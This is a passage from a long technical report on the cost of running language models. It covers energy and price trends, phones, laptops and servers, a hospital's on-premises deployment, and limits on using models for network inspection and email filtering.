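Google's median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than in May 2024. Vahdat and Dean attribute the drop to all four of these methods, along with larger batches, better chips, less idle time and efficient data centres. They don't say how much each contributed, and no one has independently verified the result. Emissions per prompt fell further, by a factor of 44, because Google also bought cleaner electricity.

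Multiplying 0.24 Wh by 33 gives a median of about 7.9 Wh for 2024. That is more than twice the 3 Wh that outsiders estimated for ChatGPT, so the fall probably started from an unusually inefficient service.

Google's way of calculating the median could also exaggerate the improvement, since it reports the average for whichever model serves the middle prompt. In the earlier invented example, a small model uses 0.24 Wh per prompt and a large one uses 3 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 40 to 60 percent, the median falls 12.5-fold, from 3 Wh to 0.24 Wh, even though neither model has become more efficient. The mean falls only from 1.9 Wh to 1.3 Wh. Google hasn't published its mix of models for either year, so it's unclear how much of the 33-fold fall came from a change in that mix.

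Better chips and data centres can explain only a small part of such a rapid fall. Vahdat and Dean report that Google's Ironwood TPU is 30 times as energy-efficient as its first publicly available TPU, from 2018, which is an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year over seven years. Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, so even perfect cooling and power conversion would save only another 8 percent of the energy.

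### The price of a fixed score

The best-known estimate of falling prices comes from the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

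Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games. They fell fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices drop quickly at first because companies can charge a premium for a new capability only until competitors catch up. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the 13-fold trend from 2023.

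Gundlach and colleagues get a slower fall, 5- to 10-fold a year, from prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They fitted the equation

log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × t

where price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, t is time in years, and the logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where gains are hardest. If b₂ is −2.3, the price of a given score falls tenfold a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, in *AI inference price trends*, ranged from 9- to 900-fold. Gundlach and colleagues think theirs is lower partly because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, where the older estimate looked at the price per token.

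They also tried to separate technical progress from competition. Anyone can rent GPUs and sell access to an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Using only open models and adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attribute about a threefold fall in price per year to better models and software. They compare this with an experiment that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on the same hardware between 2023 and 2025. If that gain took two years, it was only about 1.8-fold a year.

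*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most conservative estimate, based on 21,024 list prices and a measure of ability built from 64 benchmarks. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. Other ways of handling errors in the benchmark data give 29 to 59 percent. The decline came entirely from new models that were better for a similar price, since existing models' prices barely moved. Half of the decline occurred in two months of 2025, and the adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026.

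Most of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu averages over everything on sale. A company that keeps using an old model would see little of the 13-fold fall. Zhu couldn't establish any decline in the price per completed task, but that result is weak evidence against Epoch AI's because it relies on token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 and covers only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices.

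### A flagship and its cheaper successor

OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026. In November, its GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's overall score at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Most of the saving comes from Sol's list price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's price at launch. OpenAI hasn't published either model's energy use, so how much less computing Sol needs is unknown.

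Prices had gone up when Astra came out. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it the same overall score as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.5 times the price per token. Astra used fewer tokens, but not few enough to make up the difference. By the end of the month, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) listed costs of $3.26 per task for Astra and $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also scored Astra about six points higher. A price trend at "fixed quality" depends on how well such scores measure quality. Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks anchoring the ability scale had leaked into training data. Without those six, the estimated fall in price was much slower under two of three statistical methods.

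### What the operator pays

Electricity is a small part of what it costs a company to run a model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. If everything lasted five years, the up-front cost would come to $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the running cost. Halving the power each chip draws would then cut the total annual cost by about 5 percent at most. Getting twice as many tokens from the same chips would halve the cost per token, so operators have a much stronger reason to increase speed than to save energy for its own sake.

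The prices customers pay can also fall because investors cover a company's losses, as Nils Lehr objected in a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article. Prices would then fall faster than the company's operating costs.

### Longer answers and more users

The best available models are getting more expensive to run, even as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half the improvement in scores over time was associated with higher spending. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

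Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the burden of inference costs may not last, since the price of any given capability soon falls. That helps a user whose task stays the same, but a programmer who moves from asking for one function to having an agent write a whole program may spend more each year, even as each step gets cheaper.

Spending by AI companies suggests that use is growing faster than unit costs are falling. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures include training.

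### The price of memory

Many of the same changes increase the memory a model needs. Ma and Patterson list mixtures of experts, reasoning, long texts, and images and video as trends that need more memory capacity and bandwidth. The price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025 because manufacturers add memory by putting more chips in each stack, up to 16 in the latest generation compared with 4 in the first, and taller stacks of denser chips are harder to make and package.

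Storing a model's weights with half as many bits still saves money at those prices, since half the memory at 1.35 times the price costs about a third less. But an operator that also doubled the size of its models would need as much memory as before and pay 35 percent more for it.

In 2026, unexpected demand sharply raised the price of all memory and storage, including the ordinary kinds that had been getting cheaper. Ma and Patterson expect ordinary DRAM to resume its long decline in price relative to HBM. For now, the higher prices also affect people who want to run a model on their own computer.

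### Electricity and supply limits

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). Under governments' stated policies, the agency projects that they will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), which is growth of about 16 percent a year.

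AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is about 390 terawatt-hours, or 39 percent of the 2030 total, not counting the electricity AI already used in 2025. The figure covers training and other kinds of AI as well as language models. At 0.24 Wh per prompt, it would be enough for more than 500 prompts a day for every person on Earth. Short chats can't plausibly account for that much growth, so most of it must come from heavier uses such as training, agents and video.

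Supply may not keep up with these plans. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA sees delays in connecting new sites to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and some will never be built. If operators can't add machines fast enough, they have less reason to cut prices, even when each token takes less energy.

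### Could a hundred-thousand-fold gap close?

The small Qwen model uses about 180,000 times as much energy as fast zstd to compress text. Suppose the gap were 100,000 and the model's cost fell 13-fold a year while the conventional program stood still. The time needed to close it would be

log(100,000) / log(13) ≈ 4.5 years

The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Yearly fall | What the rate describes | Years to close the gap |
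|---|---|---|
| 33-fold | Energy of Google's median prompt, 2024 to 2025 | 3.3 |
| 13-fold | Price of a fixed benchmark score | 4.5 |
| 4.7-fold | The same price, two years after a model first reached the score | 7.4 |
| 3-fold | Price, from better models and software only | 10.5 |
| 1.8-fold | Energy on the same hardware, 2023 to 2025 | 20 |
| 1.7-fold | Price of the lowest range of GPQA Diamond scores | 22 |

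The 13-fold rate is a poor guide to this gap because it measures price, while the gap is in energy. Prices include profit margins, which can shrink only once. The rate also dropped over the first two years, from 75-fold to 4.7-fold. If it kept shrinking in the same way, the total fall would level off at around 4,500-fold and never reach 100,000-fold. Two data points can be extended in other ways, but a constant 13-fold fall ignores the slowdown.

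Costs also fall fastest for difficult tasks, where a small new model can replace a huge old one. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Jobs that conventional software can do are mostly easy, and the Qwen model that compresses text has just half a billion weights, so there is much less room to replace it with something smaller.

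Several of the technical savings also have limits. A model that already uses 4 bits per weight can shrink at most another fourfold, to one bit. Batching saves nothing more once the batch is full, and the chip with hard-wired weights has already eliminated the energy of fetching them. Better manufacturing can still reduce the energy of each operation, but zstd runs on newer chips too, so its energy use also falls.

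## On which machines can a language model run?

Almost any computer can run some language model within the limits of its memory and memory bandwidth. On small devices, heat and battery life also limit how long the model can run.

The table gives examples with 4-bit weights. Speeds marked "at most" are the bandwidth divided by the size of the weights the machine reads for each token, so real speeds are lower.

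| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth, GB per second | Power | Example model | Tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 0.5 MB, plus 4 MB of flash | – | Under 1 W | 8 million weights | About 1, measured |
| Phone | 8 to 16 GB | 51 to 60 | 2 to 10 W | 4 billion | At most 25 to 30 |
| Gaming laptop (Nvidia RTX 4050) | 6 GB on the GPU | 192 | 34 W for the GPU, on battery | 8 billion | At most 48 |
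| Ordinary PC, two memory modules | 128 GB | 102 | 24 W for the memory | 70 billion | At most 3 |
| Robot computer (Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin) | 64 GB | 205 | 15 to 60 W | 70 billion | At most 6 |
| Apple desktop (M4 Max) | 128 GB | 546 | Up to 145 W | 70 billion | At most 16 |
| Server with eight A100 GPUs | 640 GB | About 16,000 | Several kW | 671 billion, mixture of experts | About 25, measured |

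### Microcontrollers and sensors

A small language model can run on a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip like those in thermostats and fitness trackers. In *te-comp*, Ngo (2026) ran a model with 8.3 million weights on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of SRAM and 4 megabytes of flash. The model writes simple children's stories at about one token per second.

At 4.5 bits per weight, the full model would need 4.7 megabytes, more than the flash can hold. Ngo made it fit by cutting the vocabulary from 50,257 tokens to 14,632. Each token has its own list of 128 weights, so this removed 4.6 million weights, more than half the model. The finished program uses 3.62 megabytes of flash and 249 kilobytes of SRAM. The processor runs at 160 million cycles per second and spends over 40 cycles on each remaining weight, although it can do two multiplications per cycle. Unpacking the 4-bit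 numbers and reading the flash probably take much of that time.

A model this small can store almost no general knowledge. Microcontrollers are better suited to narrow jobs. For example, Ngo's software also runs image-recognition networks with 0.4 to 1.7 million weights on these chips.

A tiny model can also start a reply that a larger one finishes. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a model with 28 million weights that runs on an Orange Pi, a small single-board computer. The model writes the first few words immediately while a larger model in the cloud prepares the rest. This hides the network delay, but the device still needs a connection.

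### Phones

Ma and Patterson list a 16-gigabyte module of LPDDR5, the low-power memory in phones, at 51 gigabytes per second and 3 watts. A model with 3 billion weights takes up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The memory can therefore supply at most

51 / 1.5 = 34 tokens per second

and uses 3 / 34, or about 0.09 joules, per token. The processor's energy comes on top of that.

Measured speeds are lower, and they fall as the phone heats up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues ran a 4-bit Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on phones, generating 20 long essays in a row. Such a model could reach 68 tokens per second and would use 0.044 joules per token for memory, by the calculation above. An iPhone 16 Pro started at 40 tokens per second, dropped to about 25 by the third or fourth essay, and ended at 24. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra peaked at 12 and settled near 10,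 even with the screen off and settings chosen to limit heat. The Samsung used about 0.15 joules per token while generating text, about three times the estimate for memory alone.

The iPhone's battery fell by 5 percent over the 20 essays, so a full charge would last for about 400 essays of 819 tokens each. The Samsung's battery fell by 7 percent, although its essays were shorter. The Samsung's software took 91 seconds to process each 258-token prompt and 60 seconds to generate the essay, so if the phone drew similar power in both phases, processing the prompt used most of the energy.

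Some phones do much worse. *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that phones drew as much as 8 to 10 watts while running a model, and that 20 conversations used 6 to 25 percent of the battery in under 15 minutes. At the highest of those rates, a full battery would run out within an hour. Processor temperatures reached 80°C.

*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that slowing a hot processor can increase total energy use, because the job takes longer. On the Galaxy S24, however, energy per token ranged from 0.128 to 0.175 joules and was lowest for the last and slowest essay. Slowing the chip reduced its power by a larger proportion than it increased the time per token.

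About 4 billion weights is a practical limit for many phones, since the model shares memory with the operating system and other apps. In *The Battery Price of edge AI*, Guégain and Coignion (2026) tested models of 1 to 4 billion weights on an iPhone 14 and a Google Pixel 8. The largest model, at 6 bits per weight, failed to finish its answers on the iPhone. Four-bit weights used the least energy on both phones. Two-bit weights take less memory, but they made the models much less accurate and didn't reliably save energy.

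### Laptops and desktop computers

A laptop with its own GPU is much faster than a phone. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran the same small model on a battery-powered laptop with an RTX 4050, and it generated 132 tokens per second. The battery fell by 12 percent over 20 essays, which took about five and a half minutes. At that rate it would be empty in about 45 minutes, though they estimate that it would last two to three hours under such a load. The GPU drew only 34 watts, so the rest of the laptop probably used about the same amount.

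Many consumer GPUs have too little memory for a larger model. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) shows that a 4-bit medical model with 27 billion weights can run from a PC's ordinary memory when the GPU can't hold it. The weights take up at least 13.5 gigabytes. Ma and Patterson list a DDR5 module at 51 gigabytes per second and 12 watts, so two modules could support at most 7.6 tokens per second and would use 3.2 joules per token at that speed. That is slow for a conversation but may be fast enough to summarise a patient's file overnight.

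Apple's desktop computers let the GPU use all of the main memory, so they can hold much larger models. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) ran some of the largest open models on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory. In one set of tests, the models had to turn written descriptions into diagrams of causes and effects. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model reduced to about 3 bits per weight, passed 77 percent, compared with 75 to 89 percent for the commercial cloud models, and averaged two and a half minutes per test. But it correctly updated an existing diagram in only one of eight attempts, while most of the cloud models did so in at least five. Local models also did poorly on prompts of 80,000 to 146,000 tokens, where memory often ran short.

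Apple no longer lists the 512-gigabyte version, so a new buyer can't easily repeat the experiment.

### Vehicles and robots

A vehicle or robot may have to work where there is no network, so it needs its own computer. The Jetson board described earlier used 3.7 joules per token with a model of 12 billion weights. Generating a 100-token plan would use about 0.1 Wh.

An electric car uses around 15 kilowatts on a motorway, so a 60-watt computer would add only 0.4 percent. The extra power matters much more on a small drone. If the motors draw 160 watts, an 80 Wh battery keeps the drone in the air for 30 minutes, and a computer that draws another 40 watts would shorten the flight to 24 minutes.

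Running the board more slowly can save energy. *Sometimes Painful but Certainly Promising* (2025) found that a Jetson Orin limited to 15 watts used less energy per token than at full power with a small Microsoft model, and about the same or slightly less with the other models. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) found that an Orin used less energy than a GPU server on the test workload, even though the server's figure left out memory, fans and power-supply losses. A server that ran the models only on its CPU used by far the most energy because it took so much longer.

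Low-power accelerators are even slower and use even less power. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, with a Hailo-10H neural-network chip. It generated 6.9 tokens per second with hardly any variation and never overheated. A 500-token answer takes 72 seconds at that speed, which suits background work better than conversation. They report a total power of 1.87 watts, or 0.27 joules per token, but list the same system's idle power as about 3.5 watts. The first figure therefore probably omits part of the computer's power use, and the true energy is more likely to be at least 0.5 joules per token.

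Even a board that can run a model continuously may be too slow to use it for steering or braking.

### How many questions can a local model answer?

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token. They used about a million questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems. For the ChatGPT prompts, a local model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3 235B, a much larger model. The other questions had reference answers.

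The best single model, GPT-OSS 120B, succeeded on 71 percent of the questions, with 89 percent on chat but only 65 percent on the main set of reasoning problems. At 4 bits it needs around 60 gigabytes of memory, so it can't run on phones or most laptops. Qwen3 14B succeeded on 60 percent and Qwen3 4B on about 50 percent. In a smaller test on an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-bit version of Qwen3 4B got 38 percent right, taking 37 seconds and about 0.1 Wh per question.

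The study reports a higher headline figure, 88.7 percent, because it counts a question as answered correctly if any of the local models got it right. A real system would have to choose a model before the correct answer was known. One of the tests offers ten options per question, and if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88 percent of the time. Real models don't guess at random, but 71 percent is still a much better estimate of what one machine can do.

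The share of questions that the best local model could handle rose from 23 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2025. Part of the improvement came from larger machines. The 2023 model fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, while the 2025 model ran on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. All the questions were single exchanges, which are easier than long agent sessions.

The study's name comes from its measure of efficiency,

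intelligence per watt = average accuracy / average power

By this measure, an iPhone is nearly seven times as efficient as a workstation GPU, Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada, running the same 4-bit model. But the measure divides results by power, which doesn't account for the iPhone taking about 15 times as long to answer. When the same results are divided by energy, the iPhone is 1.3 times as efficient.

Some of the power figures also look wrong. The results for the Qwen models imply that Apple's M4 Max chip drew about 350 watts, more than twice the 145 watts at which Apple rates the whole computer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that the M4 Max is 1.4 times less efficient per watt than Nvidia's B200 when each handles one question at a time. If the M4 Max drew 145 watts or less, it would be more efficient than the B200.

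### Does running a model locally save energy?

A phone usually uses more energy per token than a busy data centre, because it reads the model's weights for one person at a time, while a busy server reads them for many people at once. Guégain and Coignion ran 18 versions of small models on an iPhone, a Pixel and a server with one A100 GPU. The server used 48 percent less energy per token than the iPhone and 65 percent less than the Pixel when it handled 100 prompts together. When it handled one prompt at a time, it used about five times as much energy per token, which was more than either phone.

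Running a language model locally uses less energy than running it on a server with almost no other users, but probably not less than using a large commercial service.

These figures exclude energy overheads for both the phone and the server. Guégain and Coignion assume that a phone charger wastes 20 percent of the electricity, that the server needs 14 percent more energy for other equipment, and that the data centre has a PUE of 1.56. With those overheads, the iPhone uses about 1.35 times as much electricity as the batched server, and the Pixel about twice as much. With a PUE of 1.09, like Google's, the ratios rise to 1.9 and 2.9. None of these ratios includes the energy the phone uses while it waits for a remote answer.

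The study finds a larger gap in emissions, five to seven times as much for the phones, because it counts the emissions from making them. It assumes that the owner replaces the phone when its battery wears out after 1,000 charges. Making an iPhone 14 causes about 48 kilograms of emissions, and over 1,000 charges its battery delivers about 12,700 Wh. Each watt-hour from the battery therefore carries

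48,190 / 12,700 ≈ 3.8 grams

of manufacturing emissions, compared with about 0.6 grams for the electricity. By this method, a battery would have to last at least 100,000 charges before local running broke even.

That result depends on why people replace their phones. An owner who buys a new phone every three years for a better camera throws away a battery with some life left, so running a model on the old phone may not have caused any extra manufacturing. Replacing only the battery would also avoid most of those emissions. The phones' higher energy use per token doesn't depend on this assumption.

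Running a model on a phone may not save battery. *EnerInfer* (2026) measured how much power a phone drew while improving the wording of a text. With the default settings, the phone drew more than 1.38 times as much power when it ran the model itself as when it sent the text to the cloud.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for a mixed system. They simulated a service that sends easy questions to small models on local computers and hard ones to a large model in the cloud. If the service chose correctly 80 percent of the time, it used 64 percent less energy than sending everything to the large model. They attribute most of the saving to the smaller models, which could also run in the cloud, and their results suggest that running them there would save more energy. Qwen3 8B used around 15,000 joules per question on the M4 Max, compared with 548 on a B200 that handled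 64 questions at once. Even if they overstated the M4 Max's power by a factor of 2.4, the B200 would use less than a tenth as much energy.

The better reasons to run a model locally are privacy and being able to work without a network.

### A trillion weights on the premises

Many hospitals and ministries can't send confidential records to an outside company, but they can run an open model on a server in their own building. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) cites an IDC estimate that equipment on customers' own premises accounted for 15.9 percent of global spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025.

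Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026 and offers it to organisations that want to host it themselves. The model has a trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The weights take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, or about 560 with the scales that quantisation needs.

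A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so it can hold the 4-bit version with about 80 gigabytes left for KV caches. The 8-bit version would need two such servers, or one with eight H200s, which have 1,128 gigabytes in total.

Prices vary widely and are rising. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the GPUs for large open models at over $200,000. *英伟达AI服务器将涨价15%！1GW数据中心成本激增50亿美元* (衡宇, 2026) gives an estimate of about $7 million for a rack with 72 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs, or $97,000 per GPU including its share of the other equipment. Four of these GPUs, which have enough memory for the 8-bit version, would cost about $390,000.

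After a planned price increase, the rack could cost $8 million and the four-GPU share about $440,000. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that the higher prices apply to systems shipped from early 2027. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the memory shortage has led server makers to raise prices for some customers months after they signed contracts.

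### A hospital in Bonn

University Hospital Bonn runs its own language model for staff who work with patient data. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and a one-week trial with 22 radiologists in July 2025. The hospital ran DeepSeek-R1 on one server with eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs. The software blocks connections to the outside. The hospital's management and its data protection and security officers had to approve the system.

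DeepSeek-R1, running on eight GPUs, took about three seconds to begin an answer and then wrote around 25 tokens per second. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token, or 18.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Together, the GPUs can read about 16 terabytes per second, enough for over 800 tokens per second. Nowak and colleagues blame the low speed on the slow links between the GPUs, and suggest newer hardware or a smaller model that fits on one or a few GPUs.

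The radiologists gave the model high marks for translating reports and correcting their language. They found the most critical errors when it wrote conclusions from a list of findings.

The server was idle for most of the trial. In its busiest hour it handled 40 requests, never more than two at once. The system is now a service for the hospital's more than 10,000 employees, so the server should be busier.

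### The price of an answer from an idle server

Suppose a server costs $400,000 and lasts three years, which works out to $365 a day. If it uses 65 kilowatt-hours a day when idle, like the H100 server described earlier, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $6.50 a day. The table divides these daily costs by the number of answers. It leaves out staff and the extra power the server draws while it works.

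| Answers per day | Cost per answer | Idle energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3.72 | 650 Wh |
| 400 | $0.93 | 160 Wh |
| 5,000 | $0.07 | 13 Wh |
| 50,000 | $0.007 | 1.3 Wh |

Ten hours a day at the peak hourly rate in Bonn would produce 400 answers. Each answer would use several hundred times as much energy as a median Gemini prompt, and the server would use nearly all of that energy while idle.

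At OpenAI's list price for GPT-6.2 Sol, an answer with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.006. The hospital's server would have to produce about 62,000 such answers a day to match that price, or about six for each of 10,000 employees. Because the server's cost is mostly fixed, it would break even at fewer answers if they were longer, about 7,300 a day with 5,000 output tokens each. An administrator paid $100,000 a year would add $270 a day and raise both break-even points by nearly three quarters.

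*From Overloaded to Guaranteed* gives an example much more favourable to buying a server. A mid-sized hospital sends 15 requests per second for 12 hours a day, which would cost $900,000 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4o prices, while a server with four A100s could do the work for a single payment of $150,000. But that is 54,000 requests an hour, and Bonn's 10,000 employees would send only about 18,000 an hour if they all used the model as much as the 22 radiologists did in their busiest hour. With 50,000 requests a day, the cloud bill in the example would be about $69,000 a year, and the server would take over two years to pay for itself, before counting electricity and staff. The local models in the example also have 7 to 30 billion weights, and models of that size are much cheaper to rent than GPT-4o.

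A hospital with one narrow task may need far less hardware. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) trained small models to pick out facts from radiology reports, and one of them matched a leading commercial model. All the small models fit on a consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The hospital can also keep the same model for years, whereas a cloud provider may change or withdraw its model.

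### Racks and data centres

The 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack have about 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough for 20 copies of the trillion-weight model at 8 bits, or for one copy and the KV caches of many users. At $7 million over three years, the rack costs about $6,400 a day. To match the $0.006 price, it would have to produce over a million short answers a day, and more to cover electricity and staff. A national health service could need that many, but a single hospital is unlikely to. A rack also draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, which few office buildings can supply.

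A data centre operator can divide a model among as many racks as the model needs and keep them busy by combining requests from millions of people. The operator still has to pay the higher hardware prices. 衡宇 cites an estimate that the latest price increase would add at least $5 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. That is about 13 percent of the $38 billion that Epoch AI gives as the cost of building and equipping one.

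## Which jobs are too fast or too numerous for a language model, and how do designers work around this?

A language model running on a GPU can't reliably act within a millisecond, and using one to read everything that crosses a single fast network link would take tens of megawatts. Filtering a large platform's email takes much less power, but still hundreds of times as much as a small classifier needs. Designers usually give most of the work to software that uses less energy and call the language model only for the cases that need it.

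### The power test and the deadline test

The power a job needs is

power in watts = items per second × tokens per item × joules per token

The job's deadline must also be longer than the time to the first useful token. That time includes the network delay, any wait for a free machine, and the time the model takes to read the input and write any thought tokens before its answer.

Many high-volume jobs consist of answering a yes-or-no question about each item. The model can answer in the same pass that reads the text, so nearly all the energy goes into input tokens. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, measured 10.1 to 13.9 millijoules per input token for models of about 4 billion weights on one H200, with 32 requests in a batch and 16,000 tokens in each request. Those figures cover only the chip; multiplying the middle of the range by 1.7, the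 ratio that Yang and Armour take from Google's data, gives about 0.02 joules per input token for the whole service. For a 70B model, the throughput figures in the section on measured energy gave about 0.24 joules.

These figures assume busy machines, though batch size matters little for input tokens. *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) reports one exception on an H100, which occurs when software pads short texts to the length of the longest one in the batch, because the chip then processes the padding too.

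For jobs with longer answers, the timing of requests also affects energy use. Delavande and colleagues report that better serving software cut the energy of a request to an 8B model from 0.12 Wh to 0.0096 Wh, and that sending one request every half second cut it to 0.0011 Wh, or 4 joules. The last figure is hard to believe because they put the GPU's idle power at around 120 watts, so half a second of waiting alone would use 60 joules.

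The table applies the power test to four jobs. The assumed sizes are 4.5 bytes per token on the network link, 500 tokens per email, and 100 tokens per table row or sensor reading. The database user waits ten seconds for ten million rows, and the control loop runs 1,000 times a second.

| Job | Tokens per second | Power, 4B model | Power, 70B model | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a 100 Gb/s network link | 2.8 billion | 56 MW | 670 MW | Microseconds |
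| Filtering 167,000 emails a second | 83 million | 1.7 MW | 20 MW | Seconds |
| Checking 10 million table rows | 100 million | 2 MW | 24 MW | 10 seconds |
| Control loop | 100,000 | 2 kW | 24 kW | 1 millisecond |

### Network traffic

A 100-gigabit-per-second link carries 12.5 gigabytes every second. Processing all of it with even the 4B model would take nearly 48,000 H200s at full power. The true number would be higher, because most network traffic isn't English text and binary data usually gives fewer bytes per token.

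A single server running conventional software can check network traffic for attacks. In *Achieving 100Gbps Intrusion Prevention on a Single Server* (2020), Zhao, Sadok and colleagues describe Pigasus, a system that inspected 100 gigabits per second using an average of five processor cores and one FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. Pigasus used 38 times less power than processors alone. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024), it checks traffic against more than 10,000 rules and tracks over 100,000 connections at once. A detector for a single kind of attack can use far less power. *A High-Throughput FPGA Architecture for Real-Time TCP-SYN Scan Detection* (2026) describes one that detects a common way of probing a network for open ports. Its estimated power use at 10 gigabits per second is 0.34 watts for the whole processing path, including 0.016 watts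 for the detection logic.

A language model would be too slow to check traffic on a fast network as it arrives, even if power were free. *Rosebud* (2022) reports that an FPGA system handling about 200 gigabits per second added 0.7 to 7 microseconds of delay. Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026), in *Jev-IDS*, cite 0.8 to 4.0 seconds for a language model to judge one network record. In 0.8 seconds, a link carrying 100 gigabits per second delivers 10 gigabytes, which the network would have to store or let through unchecked.

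Designers can reduce the work by summarising each connection as a flow, a short record of its duration, byte count and similar statistics. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that conventional classifiers took 8.6 to 37.3 microseconds per flow, so one processor core can handle 27,000 to 117,000 flows a second. If a flow takes 300 tokens, including instructions, the 4B model would need about 160 kilowatts to handle 27,000 flows a second, compared with perhaps 10 watts for the processor core.

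Severo and colleagues therefore keep their detector out of the traffic's path. It receives copies of flow records and raises an alarm afterwards. They used Jev, a model that returns probabilities for set questions instead of writing text, and gave it one labelled example per category. Jev was 4.8 times as fast as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 3.8 times cheaper. On 300 test flows, Jev found 79 percent of the attacks, and 94 percent of its alarms were correct. On a real network, where attacks are a much smaller share of the traffic, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

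The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) recommends putting fast detectors first and a large model behind them for detailed analysis. An analyst can wait several seconds for an explanation of an alarm.

### Email and posts

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 167,000 a second. That count excludes legitimate mail. Most emails can wait a few seconds, so the deadline doesn't rule out a language model.

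It also passes the power test for a company of Google's size. The 4B model would need about 1,400 H200s, costing around $25 million a year at $2 an hour each. But at the 0.02 joules per text measured in the comparison of classifiers, naive Bayes would need only about 3 kilowatts, so an operator would want a clear gain in accuracy before paying for the language model.

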